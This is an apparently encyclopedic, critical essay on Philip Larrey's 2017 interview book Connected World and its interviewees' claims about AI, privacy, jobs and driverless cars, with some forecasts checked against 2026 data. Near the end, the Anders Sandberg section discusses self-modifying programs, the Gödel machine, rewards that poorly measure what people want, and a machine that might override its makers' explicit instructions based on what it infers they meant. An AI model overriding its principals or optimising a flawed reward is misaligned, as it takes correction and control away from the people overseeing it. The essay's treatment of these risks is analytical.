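# Philip Larrey's Connected World (2017) and its interviews with technology leaders

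## The book, its author and how the conversations were made

*Connected World* is a book of interviews about how computers, networks and artificial intelligence (AI) were affecting work, privacy, education and war in the mid-2010s. Philip Larrey, a Catholic priest who then taught logic at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome, conducted the interviews, and Penguin published the book in March 2017. His best-known interviewee is Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The others include the heads of two advertising groups, a security specialist who used to write software for the US National Security Agency, a retired airline pilot and a professor of philosophy.

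### From Mountain View to the Lateran

Larrey comes from Mountain View, California, where Google later set up its headquarters. His father taught at a Catholic high school nearby, and the family moved to Seattle a few years after Larrey was born. He told the Catholic magazine Angelus that there was no hint then of what the area would become.

Larrey came to the subject through philosophy. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he took his doctorate in 1994 at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, with a thesis on "ontological commitment" in the work of the American logician W.V.O. Quine. Quine used the term for what someone who holds a theory must accept as existing. Larrey taught metaphysics in Rome and Denver, joined the Lateran in 2003, and taught logic and the philosophy of knowledge there from 2006. When the book appeared, Vatican Radio (2017) introduced him as a US-born priest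 of the diocese of Rome who held the Lateran's chair of logic (in full, Logic and Epistemology).

Larrey's interest in AI grew out of his teaching. A course on knowledge has to explain what thinking is, and he began to use machines as the comparison, as he explained years later in Boston College's *The Catholic Church and AI* (2024). He published an article on the debate about "spiritual machines" in 2003. By the time he interviewed the executives, he had followed the philosophical argument for well over a decade, through logic and metaphysics and without a background in engineering.

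### How the book came about

In 2013 Schmidt and Jared Cohen, the head of an Alphabet unit now called Jigsaw, published *The New Digital Age*, a book of forecasts about a world with billions more people online. Larrey writes that reading it first convinced him to interview prominent people about digital technology. He says this in *Big Data*, the chapter of *Connected World* that prints his conversation with the two men (the Schmidt chapter, for short).

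The first product was an Italian book, *Futuro ignoto* ("Unknown Future"), which the small Roman publisher IF Press brought out in 2014 with the subtitle "conversations on the new digital age". Larrey presented it at the Lateran on 22 October of that year. Vatican Radio's Italian service interviewed him about it, under a headline describing the digital era as an epochal challenge. Larrey writes that when he finished the book, he never imagined he would sit down with Schmidt and Cohen themselves. He met them in Rome in January 2016, shortly before the two men met Pope Francis.

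That meeting helps explain how a professor of logic reached such people. *Philip Larrey*, Penguin Random House's author note, describes him as challenging industry leaders he meets at the Vatican, and presents the book as some of the results of those dialogues. Larrey introduced Schmidt to the pope and stayed for the conversation. He was therefore partly a host when he asked his questions, which may have affected how hard he pressed.

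The book was linked to Core Values, a project in which the Lateran took part. In a flyer, Fondazione Cariplo (2017), a Milan foundation, announced *Connected World* as one of the project's first concrete results. Vatican Radio described a looser link, saying that the book expressed the project's ethos.

Penguin published *Connected World* under its business imprint, Portfolio, as a 320-page paperback priced at £15.99. It dates both the paperback and the ebook to 2 March 2017. The Japanese library catalogue CiNii lists a bibliography on pages 303 to 308, which leaves about 300 pages for the conversations and any text Larrey wrote around them.

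The full subtitle, *From Automated Work to Virtual Wars: The Future, By Those Who Are Shaping It*, covers a wide range of subjects and implies that the interviewees know what is coming because they are building it. The publisher's description is similarly broad. It opens with driverless cars, drone deliveries and autonomous weapons, and later mentions the "death of privacy". Whether the interviewees have the authority the subtitle gives them depends on who they were.

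### The speakers

Principus' *Philip Larrey*, an unsigned speaker-by-speaker summary of the book on a Slovenian website, gives the fullest public list of its speakers. The fifteen entries cover sixteen people because Schmidt and Cohen share one. The speakers are grouped below by occupation rather than in the book's order.

| Group | Speaker | Role at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Eric Schmidt | Executive chairman of Alphabet |
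| | Jared Cohen | Head of Jigsaw, formerly Google Ideas |
| | Carlo D'Asaro Biondo | President of Google for Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| | Martin Sorrell | Founder and chief executive of the advertising group WPP |
| | Maurice Lévy | Chief executive of the advertising group Publicis |
| Engineers and practitioners | Bill Shores | Engineer from the original Motorola team behind the cell phone |
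| | Franco Stefani | Industrial automation specialist at System Group |
| | Francesco Cassanelli | Retired Alitalia pilot |
| | Christopher Altieri | Journalist at Vatican Radio |
| | Breanna Fulton | Young "digital native" |
| Security and defence | Dave Aitel | Former National Security Agency developer, founder of the security firm Immunity |
| | Elliot Rosner | Cubic, a San Diego maker of military training and transport systems |
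| | Troy Anderson | Canberra, a subsidiary of the nuclear company Areva |
| Scholars | Don Norman | Design Lab; a pioneer of cognitive psychology and human-centred design |
| | Anders Sandberg | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford; also worked for the reinsurer Amlin |
| | Johan Seibers | Professor of philosophy |

The book has at least sixteen interviewees, and Piero Scaruffi may be a seventeenth. Scaruffi is a lecturer and writer who says he founded an AI research institute in Silicon Valley. The Principus summary includes his remark that self-awareness separates human from canine intelligence, and places it before the first headed entry, without a heading of its own. That position would suit a preface, or a quotation in Larrey's introduction, better than an interview, but neither the publisher's description nor the library entry credits Scaruffi with a preface.

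"Those who are shaping it" fairly describes perhaps half of the interviewees. Schmidt, Sorrell and Lévy ran companies that decided what large numbers of people saw on their screens. Cassanelli and Fulton are included because technology shaped their lives. Automation changed Cassanelli's job as a pilot, and Fulton grew up watching YouTube instead of television. Altieri worked for an institution that was still working out how to use the new media. Their chapters make the book more varied than its cover suggests and harder to describe as a set of forecasts from insiders.

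The absences matter more to a reader interested in AI. Three of the sixteen worked for Alphabet, which owned DeepMind, the London laboratory whose program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. None of the three was an AI researcher, and nobody on the list came from DeepMind or any other leading AI laboratory. Sandberg comes closest, but his institute studied the risks of advanced AI and did not build it. Larrey did know of DeepMind. He told Schmidt that he had met the team in London, and called it amazing. The list also has no regulator, trade unionist or privacy campaigner, although privacy and jobs are among the book's main subjects.

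### How the conversations read on the page

The Schmidt chapter, which Thrive Global, a website on work and wellbeing, republished in full, shows the book's format. Larrey opens with two paragraphs that say who his guests are, where they talked and why he wanted the conversation. He writes that what he learnt from them was "both consoling and, at times, unsettling", and leaves readers to work out which parts were which. The rest is dialogue, with no commentary between the answers and no closing assessment. The text keeps Larrey's short reactions and the laughter.

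In that introduction, Larrey says he aims to draw out the responses of important people to the development of digital technology. He doesn't promise to test their answers against other evidence, and the interview format leaves little room for it. If a guest gives a figure or a forecast, it goes unchallenged unless Larrey objects on the spot.

Larrey's introduction places the chapter's conversation in Rome in January 2016, but according to a bracketed note partway through, the interview ended at that point and resumed later with Schmidt alone. In the second part, Schmidt mentions AlphaGo's victory "last March", and near the end he describes meeting President-elect Donald Trump in New York the day before. At least the end of that part therefore dates from between the November 2016 election and the January 2017 inauguration, within four months of publication. All the direct questions about AI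 as a field come after the break, so Schmidt answered them after AlphaGo's victory, most of a year later than the introduction implies.

### What Larrey himself thought about machine intelligence

Larrey says little in the Schmidt chapter about his own philosophy of AI, but he set it out the same year in an academic volume published by Springer. *Would Super-Human Machine Intelligence Really Be Super-Human?* (Larrey, 2017) argues that machine "intelligence" will always differ in nature from human intelligence but will still exceed it in significant ways. Much of the reading behind the paper dates from 2014 and early 2015, between his two books of interviews.

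Larrey starts from the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. Aristotle thought that animals were intelligent, and Aquinas held that angels were far more intelligent than people, because they know things without needing senses. The idea of a mind that surpasses ours is therefore not new to a Thomist, but Larrey doubts that a faster computer would be such a mind.

Larrey's main opponent is Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms that a superior machine mind might take. It might do what a human mind does but much faster, consist of many lesser minds working together, or be better in quality, as human minds are better than those of other animals. Bostrom illustrates speed with a simulated brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one, reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Larrey replies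 that this example depends on what "reads" means. He argues that computers can already load a text into memory, but that speed alone won't make them understand it. He calls it "unwarranted" to extrapolate from fast chess programs and search engines to a general superintelligence.

Larrey supports this with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with books of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes back answers good enough to convince the people outside that a Chinese speaker wrote them, but he understands none of it. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it too handles symbols by their form, and form alone does not supply meaning. Critics answer that the whole system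 of man, books and room might understand Chinese. Larrey adopts Searle's reply that the room as a whole has no better way of attaching meaning to the symbols than the man does, and he does not take the dispute further.

This argument does not establish Larrey's conclusion. Searle believes that brains cause consciousness, so an artificial device with the same causal powers could be conscious too. He rejects only the idea that a program is enough by itself. To show that machines will *always* differ in nature, Larrey needs a stronger claim, such as the one in the tradition he comes from, that understanding is the work of a soul that does not depend on matter. He explains this view with long quotations from Aquinas but doesn't argue that it is true, and he writes that philosophers haven't settled whether the brain causes consciousness. A reader who accepts the Chinese Room argument but doubts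 that such a soul exists will therefore find no reason in this chapter to think the difference is permanent.

Larrey concedes that a sufficiently fast computer with the right software could persuade an observer that it understood a text. He writes that machines already beat people at many separate mental tasks, and that a powerful enough computer "just may" hit upon whatever extra faculties it would need to surpass them generally.

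Larrey thought common sense would be the human ability that machines took longest to match. His example is a type of puzzle named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In one, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the solver has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", the answer is the suitcase. People see this immediately, but when Larrey wrote, no program could solve such puzzles reliably. Language models trained on large amounts of text now solve them about as well as people do. This casts doubt on his further claim that common sense is "hardwired" and that nobody acquires it from experience.

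Larrey had already allowed that engineers might one day get a machine to simulate common sense, but he insisted that it still would not possess any. No test result can refute or support that claim, so his position depends entirely on the argument about meaning.

Larrey expected people and machines to work together more than to compete, and he quotes the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, who hoped in 1960 for a close partnership between human brains and computers. He answers the question in the title with yes if "super-human" describes what such a partnership can do, but no if a human being is still doing the thinking. This is slightly evasive, because the question was about machines, and Bostrom worries about machines that no longer need a partner. Larrey ends the chapter by calling our future "truly an 'unknown future'", repeating the title of his first book of interviews.

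## What Eric Schmidt and Jared Cohen said, and how Larrey questioned them

The chapter's two conversations took place about eleven months apart. The first was in Rome in January 2016, and the second, with Schmidt alone, was after he had met President-elect Trump in New York. Lashinsky's *Donald Trump’s Tech Summit Sure Included Lots of Old Companies* (2016) includes a photograph of that meeting dated 14 December 2016, and the Los Angeles Times' *What happened when Silicon Valley went to Trump Tower* (2016) names Schmidt among the guests. Schmidt told Larrey that the meeting was "yesterday", so at least the end of the second conversation probably took place on 15 December, eleven weeks before the book came out.

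The papal audience took place on Friday 15 January 2016 and lasted fifteen minutes, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Francis meets Google chief*. The Vatican declined to comment. Schmidt was filmed telling the pope "We will make it happen", but the video doesn't show what he was referring to. The church blogger Rocco Palmo called the meeting extraordinary because popes avoid private audiences with business chiefs for fear of seeming to endorse their products. In December Schmidt briefly described the meeting to Larrey. He said he had wanted to know what Francis thought of the internet. According to Schmidt, the pope worried that families no longer talked at dinner because everyone was on a phone, and he wanted the technology to reach everyone, not only an elite.

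### January 2016: identity, war and the classroom

Cohen himself chose the first question, which was what had changed since he and Schmidt published their book of forecasts in 2013. He thought they had said too little about identity. He told Larrey that everybody will have "multiple personalities" online, one for work, one for family and perhaps one for good behaviour, and that a person will be the sum of them. People have always behaved differently at work and at home, but the internet adds a lasting record, which can expose what they do in one setting to people in another. Schmidt worried about this in the second conversation, when he imagined people running for office while their teenage mistakes were still on YouTube.

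Cohen also recalled two predictions about war. The first was that cyber attacks would become serious enough to provoke physical retaliation. He cited the new sanctions North Korea faced after it hacked Sony, but sanctions are economic, so the example supports only a weaker claim. The second was that every physical war would come with a cyber war. He said that when Russia annexed Crimea, Ukraine and Russia received a disproportionate share of the world's denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. This example fits the prediction, but one case can't show that it holds for every war.

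Schmidt said that he and Cohen had underestimated both Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance and the terrorist group ISIS. They had not foreseen that videos made to terrify people could also recruit them. Larrey asked whether the future still depended on human choices. Schmidt thought so, because engineers and lawmakers could make it easier or harder for a government to spy on its citizens. Lawmakers could, for instance, require companies to hand over encryption keys. Schmidt said AI might also detect hate speech and remove it before anyone saw it. As an extreme case, he described software that recognised a preacher of mass death in every form his message took, and deleted him. He added that he was not encouraging this, only saying that someone could build it.

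On education, Schmidt predicted that "in a decade" teachers would probably have a tool that identified each student's strengths and weaknesses. It might recommend half an hour of poetry for some students and a film for others. Cohen argued that if school consists of memorising what a teacher says, a student who can look it up at home has a fair complaint.

Schmidt defended Google as a source of facts and called Twitter and Facebook largely a waste of time. As an example of learning with Google, he described watching a documentary about a criminal case and deciding that the defendant was guilty. He then read more online and concluded that he had been right. This is an odd example of learning, since the reading didn't change his opinion.

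### December 2016: AI, cars and data

Schmidt defined AI as computers doing things "that humans appear to be capable of doing". Asked about machine learning, he said that for the moment it was much the same thing as AI, and used recognizing zebras as an example. A programmer could write a rule telling the computer to look for an animal with stripes of a certain kind, or engineers could show it many pictures, each marked as a zebra or not, and let it learn the difference. He called the first method programming and the second training, and said that Google's systems used training.

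His definition concerns only what a machine does and leaves out whether it understands anything. Larrey did not raise this question, although it was the one he cared about most in his own philosophical work.

Schmidt said Google's use of AI was "very tactical". It improved search results, advertising, translation and photo recognition, much as a better engine improves a car. He said it was not yet harming jobs, and he treated the question of whether machines think independently as science fiction. When Larrey asked whether "that" concerned him, he answered, "Not in the next few years." It is unclear whether they meant jobs, thinking machines or both.

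He was much more confident about driverless cars. He said Google and others were trying to get them onto the roads "within the next year or two", and that the technology was "very close" to perfect. About 1.3 million people die on the world's roads each year, he argued, so if self-driving cars halved that, 500,000 people would be alive who would otherwise be dead. Half of 1.3 million is 650,000, so his figure was too low. The bigger weakness is that he assumed the halving and gave no crash data, yet a moment later he said there would "certainly" be fewer deaths.

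Larrey asked whether self-driving cars would have an ethical system. Schmidt said that they had rules and that their job was to protect everyone. He dismissed the familiar dilemmas in which a car must choose whom to hit, saying that they "don't really happen" and that for now the car would just stop quickly. This is a reasonable engineering answer to the dramatic cases, but it doesn't cover ordinary ones, such as how much room to give a cyclist when that means moving closer to oncoming traffic. A car's rules settle such questions on every journey, and in doing so they divide risk between people.

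On big data, Schmidt said he worried more about governments than companies, because government systems were badly designed and easy to break into. He argued that if Google violated its users' privacy, they would leave and activists would sue, so companies such as Google, Facebook and Yahoo had every incentive to prevent leaks. Yahoo was a poor example, because it had announced in September 2016 that hackers had stolen data from at least 500 million accounts, and on 14 December, the day of the Trump meeting, it announced another theft affecting more than a billion. Schmidt also dealt mainly with theft and said little about what a company may do with the data it keeps safe. Government and company data are also less separate than he suggested, since he had pointed out in January that a law could force companies to give governments their encryption keys.

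Larrey's best-prepared question was about the right to be forgotten, which under European Union law lets people have search engines remove certain links about them. He said that Google looks like Orwell's Big Brother if it removes links and careless about privacy if it refuses. Schmidt agreed that the European Court of Justice had made Google "judge and jury". He said Google had never liked the role and thought it belonged to governments, but had no choice. He guessed that the right would not spread beyond Europe.

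### Three forecasts checked in 2026

Schmidt's forecast about jobs held up for the period he gave. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used American payroll records up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 11% since November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown about 10%. Employment in the exposed group was thus about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

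The timing supports Schmidt. In November 2022, nearly six years after he spoke, young workers in exposed occupations were roughly where they had been before the pandemic relative to their peers. The gap opened afterwards, reached 15% in the data through July 2025, and has widened since. It seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show a smaller difference.

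Layoff announcements point the same way, though they are weaker evidence. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 692,510 job cuts announced by US employers from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier. According to a summary of the report by the Chinese financial site 中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), employers attributed 21% of the cuts to AI. These figures reflect plans and stated reasons, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that sales are poor. Still, Schmidt could not give the same answer now. His forecast of no harm "in the next few years" was a safe one because it did not cover the years after that.

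He was wrong about the date for driverless cars. Waymo, the Alphabet company that took over Google's car project, first offered driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, in the Phoenix area, almost four years after the interview. By September 2026 its service had reached 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day.

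Driverless cars arrived late, as a taxi service. Schmidt's main argument for them was that they could reduce road deaths, which he hoped to see halved. A service in 14 cities is too small to make much difference to a worldwide toll of 1.3 million, however safe its cars are. Ride counts can't show whether the cars are safer, and Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. To halve road deaths, driverless cars would need to replace a large part of the world's traffic.

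The decade Schmidt allowed for adaptive teaching ended in January 2026, and this forecast is harder to judge. He described a tool that would work out how each student learns and advise the teacher how to divide the lesson. A chatbot can now give that advice if a teacher describes the class, but working out how each student learns requires reliable records over time. The existence of chatbots does not show that ordinary classrooms have such a tool or that students learn more with it. The forecast should stay open until there is evidence on both points.

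Part of Schmidt's reasoning was doubtful from the start. He said the tool was possible because people learn in different ways, and gave the example of a class divided into "poets" and "movie people". This resembles the theory of learning styles, but a 2008 review led by the psychologist Harold Pashler found almost no good evidence that matching lessons to a student's style improves learning. Software that adapts to what a student already knows doesn't depend on that theory.

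### What Schmidt says now

Schmidt no longer calls the large questions distant. According to the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning*, he told an audience at Harvard in October 2023 that AI would change things so fast that people "are not going to adapt", and he warned of "extreme risks", including massive loss of life. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They treat AI that far exceeds human ability as a matter of national security, and expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects.

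In July 2026 he signed a short statement on the economics of AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. According to the statement, AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI* (Sunil, 2026) quotes its warning of "large-scale job displacement".

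Three months later, in an interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Schmidt guessed that a company of 10,000 people has "a couple of thousand" it doesn't need, because AI can do the work of coordinating everyone else. Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, reports the remark and Schmidt's example of an unnamed friend who had laid off a fifth of his staff. In 2016 Schmidt had treated the birth of a non-human mind as science fiction, but according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same interview, he now said that humanity is witnessing it.

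One friend's layoffs are weak evidence for a claim about large companies in general, and the payroll data do not yet show job losses on that scale. Fore also notes that Schmidt owns about 1% of the AI company Anthropic, a stake that could be worth $20 billion if the company goes public at the valuation it wants. Saying that AI can replace a fifth of a workforce suits him as an investor, just as saying in 2016 that AI threatened nobody's job suited him as chairman of Google's parent company. Neither interest makes him wrong, but his forecasts should be checked like anyone else's.

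By November 2026, Schmidt was complaining that the AI industry does a "terrible job" of marketing its benefits and talks only about the negatives, according to TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*. Four months earlier, he had signed one of the year's best-known warnings.

### Larrey as an interviewer

Larrey is better at following up than his friendly manner suggests. When Schmidt said that the real questions about AI were some way off, Larrey asked whether he meant jobs, whether they might arise later, and then whether he was concerned now. Those three questions led Schmidt to give a time frame that can be checked, the "next few years". Larrey also followed up on the phrase "a year or two" when they discussed cars, asking if the technology was really mature, and Schmidt conceded that it worked "most of the time".

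Larrey pressed Schmidt hardest on privacy. Schmidt described a drunk sixteen-year-old girl whose behaviour at a party ends up in an online video, and said that this was not fair to her. Larrey asked, "Are you just going to leave it at that?" Schmidt admitted that he didn't know how to fix it, then added that people should be more tolerant of the young. Larrey could have pointed out that Europe had a partial remedy in the right to be forgotten, which Schmidt had just said Google never liked applying. Instead he asked Schmidt, whose company owned YouTube, whether people sometimes blame technology for what human beings do, and Schmidt agreed.

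More often Larrey agrees and moves on. He answers "Absolutely" four times, once to the remark that "when you stop, you die". When Schmidt dismisses the ethical dilemmas of driverless cars, Larrey laughs. He calls the dilemmas interesting but doesn't pursue them, although few interviewers were better qualified to do so. The most serious omission comes in the first conversation, when Schmidt describes software that could delete a man's voice from the internet and leaves open who would decide which voices to delete. Larrey doesn't ask him about this, but says "Okay" and asks about students who would rather use Google than learn.

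Towards the end, Larrey stops interviewing. He tells Schmidt that the Holy See is "very grateful" to him, that the pope has a wonderful image but "very few clicks", and that "we need to do something". He adds that the Vatican is already working with "the YouTube people", and Schmidt offers to help. Larrey prints all of this, so readers can see the relationship, but he was seeking a favour from a company whose handling of privacy he had questioned a few minutes before.

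Larrey told Angelus years later that some people find him "too easy" on Schmidt, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. He said he understood the criticism, but that his relationships with such people depend on trust, and that one can either deal with them or alienate them. He said Pope Francis "doesn't wag his finger" at the executives Larrey brings to meet him, and that they would not come if the Vatican told them to sell their companies first.

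That is a good defence of inviting them and being polite, but a weaker one of leaving their answers unchallenged, because an interviewer can ask for evidence without demonising anyone. In the same interview, Larrey recalls asking Hassabis whether AI might go "off the rails". Hassabis assured him that the safeguards made this impossible. Larrey remarks that Hassabis knows nothing is impossible, but doesn't describe saying so to Hassabis. Larrey's own chapter suggests that he could have. When he told Schmidt that "not fair" was not enough of an answer, Schmidt took no offence and tried to give a better one.

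## What the other executives, engineers and scholars said

The other conversations are harder to study than the one with Schmidt and Cohen. Larrey's CV lists only one other chapter that appeared online, a conversation with the philosopher Johan Siebers (spelled "Seibers" in the republished text). The main source for the rest is the Principus summary, which reduces each chapter to a few short paragraphs in uneven English.

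Comparing the summary with the two full chapters shows how far to trust it. Most of the Schmidt entry follows his words in Larrey's *Big Data* closely, sometimes sentence for sentence, but it draws only on the December conversation. It leaves out everything Cohen said, as well as Schmidt's January remarks about Snowden, ISIS and schools. It also calls Google an "incubator" in healthcare, which was Larrey's word, though Schmidt accepted it. The Siebers entry credits Siebers with asking about grammar and meaning and with suggesting that machines will simulate meaning, but in Larrey's *Philosophy (Johan Seibers)*, Larrey does both. The entry also omits the strangest part of the chapter, in which Larrey wonders whether God might give a machine a soul.

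The summary contains factual slips elsewhere. It dates the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering, to 1972 instead of 1975. It describes the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, as dealing especially with nuclear weapons, when it covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. The speakers may have made these mistakes themselves. The summary is a fair guide to the topics they discussed but less reliable on their wording, and they may have discussed subjects it omits.

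### Advertising and data

Martin Sorrell's company, WPP, had about 200,000 people in 112 countries. According to Principus, he said WPP held anonymised profiles of everyone in the United States, about 300 million people. It did not know who they were but had an identifier for each. Sorrell also thought that worries about privacy fade once people trust a company's security.

A company can use an identifier of this kind to recognise the same person repeatedly, add to their record and choose what they see, all without knowing their name. Someone who matches the profile against another database may be able to recover the name. Good security keeps thieves away from the profile but doesn't limit what WPP does with it, a point Schmidt also overlooked.

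Maurice Lévy of Publicis defended advertising as a whole. He argued that it makes mass production possible and pays for the free internet, and that Google and Facebook could not have grown without it. He also linked it to a free press and democracy. Christopher Altieri, the Vatican Radio journalist, thought that information had turned into "infotainment", and that journalism, which once roused citizens, now distracted them and sapped their energy. Both men could be right, since advertising pays for journalism and also rewards whatever holds people's attention.

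Altieri and Carlo D'Asaro Biondo, Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, disagreed more directly. D'Asaro Biondo held that technology is neutral and only its use matters, while Altieri held that the medium helps determine a message's content. Altieri has the better case on advertising. A video site that earns money for every minute people watch has a reason to recommend whatever keeps them watching, and its designers build that preference in before any user makes a choice.

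D'Asaro Biondo also compared the internet to water or electricity, because people can't do without it or are worse off if they try. This comparison weakens Schmidt's assurance that users would leave Google if it violated their privacy. Dave Aitel, the former National Security Agency developer, thought that how far companies go depends more on what they can make money from than on law or engineering, and that they would stop invading privacy once it no longer made them money.

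### Pilots, factories and students

Francesco Cassanelli, the retired Alitalia pilot, described automation as a matter of cost, because a machine is cheaper than a human brain, which needs knowledge, continual training and peace of mind. He said the industry wanted everything standardised, including pilots, but also expected pilots to work perfectly with each new machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described a related problem in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work, so operators get less practice, but they must still step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most.

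Franco Stefani, whose company automates factories in 25 countries, was more optimistic. He said machines can do hard work but can't replace the human will to do something, which he identified with imagination and the feeling that drives people to act. But this doesn't protect factory workers' jobs, because one owner can supply the will while machines do the work of hundreds. Stefani also said that people must remain in charge of what happens around them, but the machines' lack of will doesn't guarantee this.

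Several speakers worried about how people learn. Bill Shores, an engineer on Motorola's original cell phone team, complained that students who have Google want the answer and don't care how anyone reached it. Don Norman, the design scholar, called lecturing the worst way to teach. He also observed that when people find no mistake in the steps of a long argument, they accept the conclusion without checking the assumptions. A good example is Schmidt's case for driverless cars, which began by assuming that they would halve road deaths.

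### Training for war and paying for security

Nobody in the summary discusses autonomous weapons, a topic Penguin used in advertising the book. Elliot Rosner's company, Cubic, sold simulations and laser systems that let soldiers practise combat without live ammunition. It also ran London's Oyster travel card, and Rosner thought the travel data could make Cubic a useful partner for transport authorities.

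Troy Anderson, who worked for the nuclear company Canberra, said that a power plant usually has separate networks for its business and its instruments. He attributed Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, to the United States and Israel, as press investigations have. Separating the networks would not necessarily stop such a worm, because Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks to machines with no internet connection. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Anderson added that computing was moving out of desktop machines and servers into ordinary devices, which gives attackers more places to start.

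Aitel thought that society had spent a great deal on security technology that does not work. He thought this was because everyone calls cyber security the biggest issue in the world but hopes somebody else will pay for it, as with pollution. He distinguished fears from priorities, which are the things people spend money and time on, and considered the confidentiality of data only a fear.

He was just as sceptical of governments. In his account, Google had hoped that the US government would deal with Chinese hackers, but the government did nothing and still expected Google to build a back door into Android phones for its own use. He predicted that a Chinese firm would then sell phones without that back door, and that Europeans would buy them. He also did not want perfect security, which he called a kind of tyranny, because he thought some insecurity leaves people a degree of freedom.

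### Sandberg on catastrophe and self-modifying programs

Anders Sandberg spoke mainly about existential risk, meaning a risk that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. He said the world had sometimes escaped disaster by luck, as in the Cuban missile crisis. Sandberg worked at Oxford. Principus says that James Martin, who had made a fortune in computing, paid for a school there to work on the coming century's biggest problems. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, describes how Nick Bostrom heard of Martin's plan and argued for including his own subjects. Sandberg also worked for the reinsurer Amlin, and he recalled a crisis around 1990 when reinsurers owed one another more than they could pay. He warned that the models everybody used were not true. If many insurers share a wrong model, the same event can ruin all of them.

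Sandberg and Larrey discussed whether a programmer could build Immanuel Kant's ethics into an AI. Kant held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Sandberg thought Kant would probably deny that a machine is a moral agent. Kant's ethics is for beings who freely adopt their principles, and a program that merely checks its actions against a list does not obviously do that. Sandberg added that a machine can be dangerous without being a moral agent.

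He then turned to self-modifying software, which can rewrite its own code. According to the summary, he worried that such a machine might start to consider what its makers intended instead of what they explicitly said. This may be a garbled version of the more familiar worry that a machine will follow its instructions literally and miss their purpose. It could also be a separate worry, that a machine inferring what people "really" meant may get it wrong and override them. Readers would need the full chapter to know which he meant.

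Sandberg said that self-modifying programs had existed for some time but that few people used them, because something unintelligent that changes itself will do something stupid. He discussed the Gödel machine as a possible answer. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this design in 2003. One part of the program does its ordinary work, such as steering a robot, while another part searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, its surroundings and the reward it should collect. It looks for a proof of one kind of statement:

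*expected reward after switching to the new code now > expected reward after keeping the old code and searching on*

When the program finds a proof that a change to its code would help, it installs the new code, which may replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs. The comparison includes the chance of finding a better change later, so the program won't accept a small gain if it can show that waiting is worth more. The Gödel machine is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself. He also showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine may miss changes that would have helped.

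This design rules out the stupid changes Sandberg described if the axioms are true. But nobody has a complete and correct set of axioms for the world outside the computer, and useful proofs may take far too long to find. The larger problem is that "better" means only "more reward". If the reward is a poor measure of what people want, the machine will install changes that provably make it better at the wrong task.

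Engineers who build self-improving programs have since tried doing without the proofs. In 2025 researchers at the company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia presented a "Darwin Gödel Machine", which rewrites its own code and tests the new versions on programming tasks. Tests are much easier to run than proofs are to find, but they guarantee much less. Sandberg has kept to these subjects since moving to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where, according to unNatural Selection's *Neurotech*, he studies how to manage unlikely risks with very large effects. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *What Happens After Superintelligence?* he was still explaining why reliable AI systems are hard to design.

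### Siebers on meaning

Siebers, who taught philosophy and religion at Middlesex University, asked whether a machine could mean anything by its words. He and Larrey mention the June 2015 attack on tourists at Sousse, Tunisia, as having happened "several months ago", so they probably talked in late 2015 or early 2016, before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and years before ChatGPT.

Siebers holds that language and thought contain something that neither rules nor statistical patterns can capture. His reasons are that meaning always includes something speakers receive from outside and don't produce themselves, and that one can always go deeper into it. He concludes that meaning cannot be an operation that any person or machine carries out.

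Neither of Siebers's reasons is strong enough. A few rules of grammar can generate an unlimited number of sentences, so endlessness alone does not rule out a finite procedure. Siebers is thinking of depth more than number, but then he would need to explain why a procedure can't reach that depth. As for language coming from outside, a language model also gets its language from outside, from text that people wrote.

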